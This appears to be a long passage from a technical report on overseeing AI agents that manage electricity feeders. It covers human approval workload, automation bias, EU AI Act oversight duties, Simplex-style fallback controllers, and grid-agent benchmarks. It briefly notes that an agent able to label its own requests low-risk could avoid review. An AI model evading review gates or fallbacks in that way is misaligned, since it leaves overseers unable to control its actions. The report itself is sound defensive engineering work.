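Nearly all of the gate's mistakes in this study occurred when a phase label was wrong and the trial step was quarter-size. Under those conditions, 44 of the 135 actions it verified were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 when the label was wrong but the step was half-size. An operator could treat a pass on the quarter-size step as inconclusive and either take a second set of readings or send the request to a person with the result of each check attached.

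## Human approval

Sending a doubtful request to a person helps only if that person can catch what the automatic checks missed. An operator who sees the same wrong voltage reading as the agent will probably approve the bad release.

### Before, during or after the action

Approval before action keeps the equipment from moving until a person agrees. It is the only form of human oversight that can prevent the first bad action, so operators need it for actions that they can't undo or that cause harm faster than anyone can react.

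Under supervision, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Suppose the true starting voltage is 1.045 instead of 1.042, and the agent releases one site every two minutes, each adding about 0.001. A supervisor watching an independent meter would see about 1.050 after the fifth release and could stop the sixth. If the agent released all six sites at once, the supervisor could only shorten the breach.

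Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is too late to stop them, but it can prevent the same mistake from happening again. For example, an engineer who compares a month of predicted and measured voltages might discover that one site is listed on the wrong phase. Review is also the best way to find errors too small to notice one at a time.

An operator can combine approval, supervision and review on one feeder. It might require approval for releases that leave little margin, supervise the rest, and review all releases weekly.

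### When approval protects

Approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough time, information from a source other than the agent, the skill to use it, and the authority to refuse. The system also needs a safe outcome for requests that nobody answers.

If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the reviewer can check that a voltage of 1.042 plus a rise of 0.006 makes 1.048, but not whether the voltage really is 1.042. A meter reading would help, but the reviewer also has to know what could make the predicted 1.048 wrong, such as a factory shutting down in the next few minutes.

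Operators can lose the authority to refuse in practice, even if the rules don't change. A refusal has a visible cost, about $200 of lost solar power in the earlier example, while nobody sees the accident that a correct refusal prevents. If managers ask operators to explain every refusal but never an approval, operators will learn to approve.

If the human approver doesn't answer a request, the safe default depends on the action. A request to raise an export limit should lapse, which leaves the site at 60%. A request to lower the limits after the factory shuts down should go ahead without an answer, because waiting is more dangerous. The operator therefore has to set the default for each type of action in advance.

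### Two hundred requests in a shift

The solar agent's permission allows one release every two minutes from 10:00 to 16:00, so one agent on one feeder can make up to 180 requests a day. A control-room operator who received 200 requests in an eight-hour shift would have 2.4 minutes for each, even with no breaks and no other work.

An approver might need six minutes to check a request properly by looking at the meters, confirming the switch positions and rerunning the network study. At that rate, 200 requests would take 20 hours. One person can check 80 in an eight-hour shift, so the other 120 must wait, lapse or get a much quicker look. Checking all 200 properly in one shift would take three people.

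Even a manageable number of requests causes delays, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes s minutes to check, the average wait in the long run is

wait = s × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the checks take up. The table uses six minutes per check.

| Requests per shift | Share of the shift spent checking | Average wait before a check starts |
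|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 70 | 87.5% | 21 minutes |

The permission also requires a state estimate less than a minute old. Even with 40 requests, the estimate behind a typical request is too old by the time the reviewer answers, so the gate must recalculate after approval. With 60 requests, many five-minute approval tokens would expire before anyone looked at them.

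A good gate also makes it harder for the reviewer to stay attentive. In the earlier example, where 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and the gate catches 95% of those, only about 1 in 19,600 of the requests that pass is unsafe. At 200 requests a shift, the reviewer would see an unsafe one roughly every 98 shifts, so someone who approved everything without looking would go months without approving an unsafe request.

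### What happens when the advice is wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people sometimes follow a system's wrong advice and sometimes overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

A limited search found no controlled experiment that gave control-room operators wrong AI advice and counted how many followed it. The closest is *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students with some staff who knew the process, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had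 procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI decision-support system. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

Comparing the third and fourth groups separates the effect of the AI from that of the other tools. But the experiment was designed to measure the benefits of support during plant faults, so it can't show how many people would have followed bad advice.

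AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, may eventually fill this gap. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, its page in the EU research database CORDIS, the project has defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and ways to measure operators' workload and trust. The project's report for the year to September 2025 gives no results from tests with operators. The project runs until March 2027.

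*Beyond Recommendations*, a 2024 study of AI support for diverted flights, provides better evidence on wrong advice. Pilots had to choose an alternative airport. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which was also the airline's preference, but the airport was running out of capacity. If pilots said they would ask air traffic control about the traffic, the researchers told them about the capacity problem. There were four groups of eight pilots, including a baseline group, and 1, 6, 4 and 3 pilots in them still chose Hanover.

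Those groups are too small to rank the displays reliably. For the feeder, the more useful lesson is that the decisive fact came from outside the AI system. Some pilots also found the AI's red highlights hard to ignore even when they judged the problem minor, so a coloured warning on an approval screen can influence a decision as much as the number beside it.

### Who follows wrong advice

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Among the nine, the studies that did the same had much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Control-room operators do have that incentive, though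 200 requests a shift could weaken it.

Expertise doesn't stop people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on a tutoring task. On questions where the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than a control group without them. Tutors did better overall than the online participants, but the difference was not statistically significant when the AI showed only its reasoning.

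People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The rate of automation bias, measured as following incorrect advice, was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' greater resistance to bad advice didn't seem to make them more willing to accept good advice. The experiment didn't measure how often people would miss a problem that the AI never mentioned, which is the greater worry when an agent reports that all is well.

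These rates don't transfer to a control room. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of people's reliance on AI used lay people or crowd workers. An operator who wants to know how often its own staff would catch an unsafe release has to measure it.

### Evidence that advice helps

When operators reject correct advice, they can lose a valuable benefit. The strongest example in infrastructure is still Google's data centres, where cooling energy fell by 40% while an AI advised the operators. There was no control group of operators without the AI, so other changes may have contributed.

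The best-documented case on the grid is GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by switching connections in the network. *GridOptions Tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* reports that the tool's strategies were significantly better than those operators already knew. This comparison of strategies doesn't show whether operators made better decisions with the tool than without it, or whether they noticed when a suggestion was poor.

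Viebahn and colleagues (2025) describe GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room, and they evaluate its user experience. Such a tool can improve operators' decisions only if they find it usable, but being easy to use can also make its bad suggestions easier to accept.

### Making review work

The most direct way to reduce overload is to require approval only for high-consequence actions. Suppose the gate predicts that 160 of the 200 releases will leave the highest voltage below 1.03, and the operator lets those go ahead under supervision. Checking the other 40 takes four hours, half of the shift.

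The gate has to sort the requests, because an agent that could label its own requests as low-risk could avoid review. The gate can sort wrongly if its state estimate is wrong, so the threshold needs a wide margin. In the earlier example, false data lowered the estimate by 0.008. With an error of that size, the true value for a prediction of 1.03 would be 1.038, which is still safe.

The approval screen should show an independent meter reading and its time next to the agent's figure, and refusing should take no more clicks than approving. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Many operators probably won't check the meter if they have to open another program and search for it. Even with the reading on the screen,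 wrong phase labels would mislead the operator, as they misled the anchored check.

The operator could check the meters and record how many sites they would release before the screen shows the agent's recommendation. If they would release two and the agent recommends six, the difference gives them a reason to investigate. The tutoring study offers some indirect support, since people who never saw the AI's wrong suggestions made fewer mistakes, but it didn't test whether answering first protects people who see the suggestion afterwards. The extra step also takes time, so it makes more sense for 40 requests than for 200.

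Operators also need to keep practising manual operation. Amazu and colleagues warn that people who spend long periods only monitoring can be out of touch with the process when an alarm suddenly makes them responsible for it. A utility could have its staff set the export limits without the agent for one shift a month. This would waste some solar power, and none of these studies shows how much practice is enough, but the utility would find out before an emergency whether its staff can still do the job.

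Reducing the workload doesn't make unsafe requests more common, so a reviewer with only 40 requests to check might still meet a real one only once every 98 shifts. A utility can measure reviewers' attention sooner by planting unsafe requests that the system will never carry out. If it plants one per shift and reviewers catch 90 of 100, it knows their catch rate to within about six percentage points.

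Choosing how many requests to plant takes some care. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment with 35 clinicians that involved the same choice. The researchers wanted enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system.

Ordinary records can help between these tests. Amazu and colleagues tested whether data that a plant's control system can record, such as reaction times and the number of screens opened, could predict how well operators would handle an alarm, and found some useful predictors. If the feeder's reviewer made a run of approvals within ten seconds, without opening a meter reading, that would be a reason to reduce the reviewer's workload before blaming them.

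### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's introduction says systems intended solely to optimise performance don't perform a safety function.

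*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, describes a further condition for high-risk status: the organisation using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large utility with that designation but not at a small one without it.

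The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, and an assistant that gives recommendations by predicting electricity consumption as not high-risk. The distinction is finer for software that detects anomalies in grid data. It is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, but not if it merely flags anomalies for an operator to check, and one control-room program could easily do both.

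The solar agent's purpose is to recover wasted power, which looks like optimisation, so it probably falls outside the category while it only makes recommendations. If it controlled export limits directly, its failure could damage customers' equipment, and it would be harder to argue that the second half of the definition doesn't apply. An AI model used as the gate would fit the category more clearly, because its purpose is to prevent unsafe voltages.

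The main duties for these infrastructure systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Article 1(40) of the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. Under Article 1(39), a system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing an agent's language model might count as a significant change, so installing a system early may not exempt a utility permanently.

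### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

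The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements overlap with most of the conditions for useful approval, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Supervision with the power to intervene could be enough for some systems. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification. It also doesn't limit how many requests a reviewer may be given, so a utility that gives one person 200 requests a shift would have to judge for itself whether that person can oversee the system "effectively".

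The stop button is hard to provide on a feeder because stopping the solar agent doesn't lower the export limits it has already raised. If the factory shuts down after the agent is stopped, something else has to return those limits to 60%.

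## Falling back to a simpler controller

A fallback controller, a simpler program that engineers have verified separately, returns the export limits to 60% after the solar agent stops. It only has to keep the voltage within its limit, so it doesn't need to judge when releasing solar power is worthwhile.

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it runs and overriding its main controller when that controller would make it unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter that passes commands through unchanged unless they threaten safety. The main controller can be conventional software, a neural network or a person.

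### The Simplex architecture

A long-established form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for process control that was already 20 years old. It has four parts:

- a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, such as an AI system;
- a monitor that tracks the state of the equipment;
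- a fallback controller that engineers have verified;
- a switching rule that determines which controller is in charge.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety argument doesn't depend on how the capable controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. A utility could replace its agent's language model without verifying the fallback again, although a worse model would trigger the fallback more often.

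*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the monitor and the fallback must both run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one leaves the equipment unprotected. *S3A* (2012) puts them on a separate chip, where malware in the main controller can't reach them. On the feeder, they could run on a substation computer that the agent can't log in to.

Some fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks them during operation. The system accepts a command only if it has also found a complete safe path from the state the command leads to. If it can't find a new path at the next step, it follows the last one it checked. In a case study with simulated F-16 aircraft, the design prevented collisions even though the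 neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

### The recoverable region

The switching rule has to hand over control while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable region is the set of all recoverable states.

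It is smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

As an example of how to calculate the boundary, suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a water tank, and the level is rising by 0.05 m a minute. The monitor takes 2 minutes to confirm that the level has passed a threshold, and handing control to the fallback takes another minute. The fallback then closes the valve steadily over 3 minutes, which lets in as much water as 1.5 minutes of full flow.

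| Stage | Duration | Equivalent full flow | Rise in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.100 m |
| Switching | 1 minute | 1 minute | 0.050 m |
| Valve closing | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 0.075 m |
| Total | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 0.225 m |

If no water leaves the tank in the meantime, the threshold must be at least 0.225 m below the overflow. If the sensor may read 0.05 m too low, the distance grows to 0.275 m. In general,

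distance below overflow = rate of rise × (detection time + switching time + half the closing time) + sensor error

For a tank that overflows at 4 m, the threshold is 3.725 m. If the threshold were 3.8 m, the fallback would take over at 3.95 m even with an accurate sensor, which is too late to prevent an overflow.

The rate in the formula should be the fastest rise the AI system could cause, not the usual one. If the system can start a second pump that doubles the flow, the distance becomes 0.5 m. Denying it permission to start that pump therefore also enlarges the recoverable region. Cutting detection time from 2 minutes to 30 seconds would shorten the distance by 0.075 m at the original rate.

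The feeder is harder to protect because its voltage can jump. Suppose the factory's demand lowers the highest voltage by 0.005 per unit. With six solar sites released, the voltage is 1.048, and a sudden factory shutdown would raise it to 1.053. The fallback can end this breach by returning the sites to 60%, which lowers the voltage to 1.047, but it can't act before the jump. If the feeder has to stay within its limit through a factory shutdown, only three sites can be at 80%, instead of six. The alternative is to accept a breach that lasts until the fallback's commands take effect.

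### How a fallback differs from a gate or a trip

A gate checks one proposed command, and if it rejects the command, the equipment stays as it is. This doesn't help when the factory shuts down and leaving the limits unchanged is dangerous. A fallback controller can act without a proposal from the agent.

A safety instrumented system acts by itself, but it usually stops the process. On the tank, a separate float switch could cut power to the pump at 3.95 m, provided the flow stops within seconds. The fallback takes over earlier, at 3.725 m, and can keep regulating the level. An operator should keep the float switch even with a good fallback, because a faulty level reading could mislead both the AI system and the monitor, and the switch can use a different sensor.

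### A test on a solar inverter

Damare and colleagues used an industry-standard simulator to test Simplex on controlling the voltage of a solar inverter in a microgrid, a small network that can run with or without the main grid. The capable controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the fallback was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency as power changes. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts.

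To find states from which the fallback was safe, they used a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive everywhere else. Under the fallback, it must also satisfy

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0. The value of h therefore can't fall below zero while the fallback is in charge.

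Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts the value of h after the neural network's next command and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over. It also takes over if any measurement is so close to the edge of its permitted range that it could leave the range before the next check.

In ordinary runs, the neural network settled the voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the equipment connected, while the droop controller took 102 to 116. The monitor never switched controllers in these runs. To test the monitor's timing, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The fallback took over at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, below the limit of 0.4944 and about three control periods before the voltage would have exceeded it. The switching rule therefore excluded little of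 the usable voltage range.

They then searched for small input changes that would make the neural network produce a dangerous command. Starting from 100,000 states in each of three configurations, they found 8, 6 and 5 successful attacks. All of these attacks caused violations when the neural network ran alone, but none did with Simplex.

The proof covers a noise-free mathematical model of the microgrid. That model matched the simulator closely, with average voltage differences of 0.12% or less, but a real microgrid could differ more. Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to future work, and they didn't test a battery that switches between charging and discharging during a run.

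The neural network was also a controller with only one job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for physical systems that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well the design would contain an agent that can choose among many tools.

### Returning control to the AI

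If the fallback returns control to the AI system as soon as the danger passes, the AI system may cause the same problem again, and the two controllers may keep alternating. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators. On the feeder, it would also make every customer's voltage rise and fall repeatedly.

The usual remedy is to require a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, defines a "safe" region and a smaller "safer" one for this purpose. On the tank, the fallback could take over at 3.725 m and keep control until the level falls to 3.4 m. Damare and colleagues return control only when

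h ≥ m × η × |dh/dt|

where η is the length of a control period and m is the number of periods for which the system should stay safe at its current rate of change. With m between 2 and 4, the fallback kept control for an average of 0.02 to 0.06 seconds.

That was enough time to retrain the small neural network. The retrained network still failed in some of the attacks when m was 2, but it withstood all of them when m was 3 or 4. A language-model agent wouldn't normally learn from the handover, so waiting longer wouldn't fix the problem that caused it.

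A latched design is safer for such an agent because the fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator finding the cause and deciding to hand control back. The delay wastes some solar power but doesn't endanger the feeder. The agent should start again from current measurements, because its old plan may be based on six sites still being at 80%. Before returning control, the operator could let the agent propose actions for an hour or so without carrying them out.

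### When switching off is dangerous

Fail-safe design makes equipment go to a harmless state when something breaks, often by stopping. A lift that cannot move with its doors open inconveniences people, but they can take the stairs. Fail-operational design keeps an essential function running after a failure, because stopping it would cause harm.

Hobbs and colleagues make a similar distinction for vehicles. A car can stop in a safe place, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback controller might make it circle at a safe height.

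Power and water supplies are more like the aeroplane. Closing the tank's inlet valve prevents an overflow, but a tank at 3.7 m then runs dry in about two hours if a town's demand lowers the level by 0.03 m a minute. A better fallback would close the valve when the tank is nearly full and open it again when the level drops. A fallback for an agent that balances supply and demand on a microgrid has to keep balancing them.

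Turning off all the panels on the example feeder would remove the high voltage, but it would also waste power and make the feeder draw more from the substation. Returning to 60% is better because the feeder already ran safely at that setting.

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell infrastructure operators to make AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". They want operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's outputs become too inaccurate. They also want operators' safety and incident procedures to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies don't say what the thresholds should be. A plan to replace the AI with a person works only if staff have kept up their manual skills.

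### Lost messages and unfinished work

A fallback controller in the control room can't control an inverter that has lost its connection. Many devices hold their last setting when this happens, which may be safe for only a short time. If the tank's valve stays open, the level rises from 3 m to the overflow at 4 m in 20 minutes. An inverter can safely hold a 60% limit, but an 80% limit is safe only while the factory is running.

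Giving the riskier setting an expiry time works better. An inverter could accept the 80% limit for ten minutes, then return to 60% unless a new command renews the higher limit. The setting would then also expire if an agent crashed or lost its permission after releasing power. A very short expiry time would waste power during every brief network fault, while a long one would leave an unsafe setting in place. The sites should also return to 60% gradually or at slightly different times, so that a lost connection doesn't remove 1.2 MW at once.

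Commands, like approval tokens, should also expire if they aren't executed in time. Otherwise, a release delayed by the network could reach an inverter after the fallback has lowered its limit, and raise the limit back to 80%. The inverter should reject old messages and any command from a controller that is no longer in charge.

The monitor also has to detect missing data. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component sends regular "heartbeat" signals and that readings fall within a reasonable range.

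Some work is dangerous to abandon halfway. Suppose an agent has to move a street from one feeder to another without cutting its power. It closes the switch to the new feeder, then opens the switch to the old one. If the agent fails between these steps, the two feeders stay connected, and a fault on one could affect both. If it opens the switch to the old feeder first, a failure between the steps leaves the street without power.

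The fallback therefore needs a prepared response for every intermediate state, such as finishing or undoing the job. It also needs measurements of the actual switch positions, because a command the agent sent may never have arrived. A plan shouldn't start unless the fallback can recover from every step. The six solar releases are much easier, since the fallback can lower the sites in any order.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

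The best-known operational example of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

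Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. The system takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. The F-16 version always performs the same manoeuvre: it rolls the wings level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can test one manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognise it from their training. The system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time.

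Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers settled on 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They did not count any later activation as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

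The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates it can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both organisations helped develop the system, and these totals don't show how often it failed or intervened unnecessarily. Still, saves of real aircraft are stronger evidence than simulations.

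The F-35 received the technology in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of aircraft. Israel's F-16s will also get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Auto GCAS is difficult to add to older aircraft. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes delays in Taiwan, whose older F-16s have analogue flight controls. In January 2026, one of these aircraft crashed into the sea before it had received the system. A former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system relies on data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. A feeder's fallback controller would have the same weakness if it relied on the agent's state estimate.

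Civil aviation is at an earlier stage. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes 53 test flights, totalling 61.3 hours, of a version for light aircraft. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. The paper proposes sending the system's commands through a certified autopilot, which would carry them out only at normal rates. A wrong command then couldn't cause a violent manoeuvre, though it could still steer the aircraft towards danger. On the feeder, the fallback's commands could go through similar rate limits.

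Two fallbacks can also conflict. For example, an aircraft close to the ground might need to descend to avoid another aircraft. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a system that combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance so that it can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers. Hobbs and colleagues say this kind of integration costs more than running separate systems and dealing with the most urgent danger first. The same kind of conflict could arise on a feeder, because cutting solar output lowers the voltage but makes the substation supply more power, which could overload a line.

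## What tests can show

Auto GCAS has a track record on real aircraft, but almost all the results for grid agents come from simulations. A report that a gate made no unsafe releases can mean several things. An operator has to establish four separate claims before relying on an agent and its gate on a live feeder.

| Claim | On the solar feeder | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The software follows its rule | The gate refuses every release with a predicted voltage above 1.048 | Conformance tests, or a proof about the code |
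| The rule keeps the modelled system safe | On a simulated feeder, approved releases stay below 1.05 even when some readings are wrong | Simulation with a hidden true state |
| The model matches the real system | Real lines, meters and inverters behave as the simulation predicts | Hardware in the loop, shadow operation |
| The whole works in operation | Agent, gate, operators and fallback together keep the voltage within its limit | Staged release |

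*TwinGridShield* reported zero unsafe releases, which supports only the claim that the software follows its rule. Xia's feeder study also tests whether the rule keeps a modelled grid safe, because it uses a separate "true" feeder. Neither study compared its model with a working grid.

### From the test bench to the feeder

A conformance test gives the software inputs for which engineers already know the right answer. For the solar gate, they would try export limits of 80% and 81%, predicted voltages of 1.048 and 1.049, and a state estimate that is one second too old. Errors in this kind of code tend to occur at the boundaries, so a few dozen cases near those boundaries can reveal more errors than thousands of random ones.

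In a simulation with a hidden true state, one model stands in for the real grid, and the gate receives only readings and records, some of which are wrong. The test covers only the errors the researchers thought to include. Xia's simulation, for instance, represented the feeder as a series of steady-state snapshots, and all the near-limit requests arose downstream of the same voltage regulator.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to a simulated grid. The simulator calculates the voltage at site 4, an amplifier applies it to a real inverter, and the simulator reads back the power that the inverter delivers. Such a test could reveal that the inverter takes 20 seconds to apply a new limit, or reads "80" as kilowatts, but it can't reveal a wrong phase label on the actual feeder. Xia lists hardware-in-the-loop tests with inverters, and emulated communication networks, as next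 steps for his gate.

Operators need testing too. AZoM reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will try different scenarios with AI tools in its Electricity Infrastructure Operating Center, where mistakes would not endanger a live grid.

In shadow operation, the agent receives live data and makes decisions, but the system only records them. This exposes the agent to late readings, odd weather and maintenance work that no simulation included. But it doesn't show what the agent's releases would have done. If the agent decided to release six sites and the operator released none, engineers can learn little from the measured voltage about whether releasing six would have been safe. Shadow operation is more useful when an operator makes the same release by hand, because engineers can then compare the predicted voltage with the measured one.

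Staged release gives the agent a little real authority and extends it as evidence accumulates. It is the only stage that tests how the agent affects the feeder and the people who work with it, and the only one in which a failure reaches customers.

### PowerAgentBench

Benchmarks for grid agents mostly belong to the simulation stage. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out a steady-state engineering study and back up its findings. The pilot uses a standard 39-bus network with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 pairs that could fail together. The agent may simulate only 80 of these pairs and must then report the 20 it considers most dangerous.

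A hidden evaluator simulates all 1,035 pairs and compares the agent's report with the true worst 20. The main score counts only pairs that the agent both reported and simulated, which excludes lucky guesses. Each agent faced eight versions of the network with different loads and generation.

| Method | Share of the worst 20 pairs reported with evidence |
|---|---|
| Script that tries the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
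| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% |

A simple script beat every language model, which is a good reason to include one in similar comparisons. The agents failed in different ways. Mistral-Nemo stopped after an average of 28 simulations. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. GPT-5.5 worked through the whole procedure every time, but its score varied widely between versions of the network. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by changing generation, although they had a tool for it.

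The benchmark also defines a "false-safe rate", the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's evidence-backed report. It counts the worst 5% of pairs, 52 of them, as dangerous, but the agent can report at most 20, so even a perfect report would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The published results table does not include this measure.

The pilot uses DC power flow and has no voltage or reactive-power limits, so it can't test the solar request. It varies the operating conditions but, as Xia points out, never gives the agent false evidence. A high score would mean an agent is good at finding dangerous failures on this network when its data are correct.

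The companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, covers changes over time. In one task, the agent must repair a faulty model of a solar plant by changing only four controller settings. It has five attempts to pass eight tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine.

In the other task, the agent ranks ten short circuits using stored results from similar cases, simulates the three it ranks worst, and tests possible remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku in seven, and a small Qwen model in none. The failed Haiku and Qwen runs mostly came from trouble operating the simulation software, not from misjudging the short circuits. According to the paper, both tasks simplify production work, including the modelling of protective equipment and the criteria individual grid operators apply.

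*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 families of tasks, and the best agents score near the maximum on its compact tier. Those scores show less than they seem to, because the scoring programs are simplified stand-ins for full simulators. *PowerBench* (2026) finds that frontier models do reasonably well on tasks that involve one device but struggle with tasks that involve several. In many of the failures, the agent had already retrieved the evidence it needed.

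A single score would hide most of these differences. Rojas and colleagues propose separate measures for usefulness, correctness against a solver, faithful reporting and safe failure, and cost and speed. Safe failure probably matters most to an operator, but PowerAgentBench's published results give the least information about it.

### The Energy Department's testbed

The U.S. Department of Energy's energy-security office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built Stormbreaker to test language models and agents in power systems and operational technology (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). The department argues that an ordinary benchmark varies only the model, while an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings.

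Stormbreaker therefore supports two kinds of experiment. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more components and measures the effect. An engineer could keep the same model and network but reword the solar agent's prompt or remove its meter-reading tool. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. On the feeder, an engineer might increase a sensor error from 0.001 to 0.010 per unit to find the level at which the agent first recommends an unsafe release.

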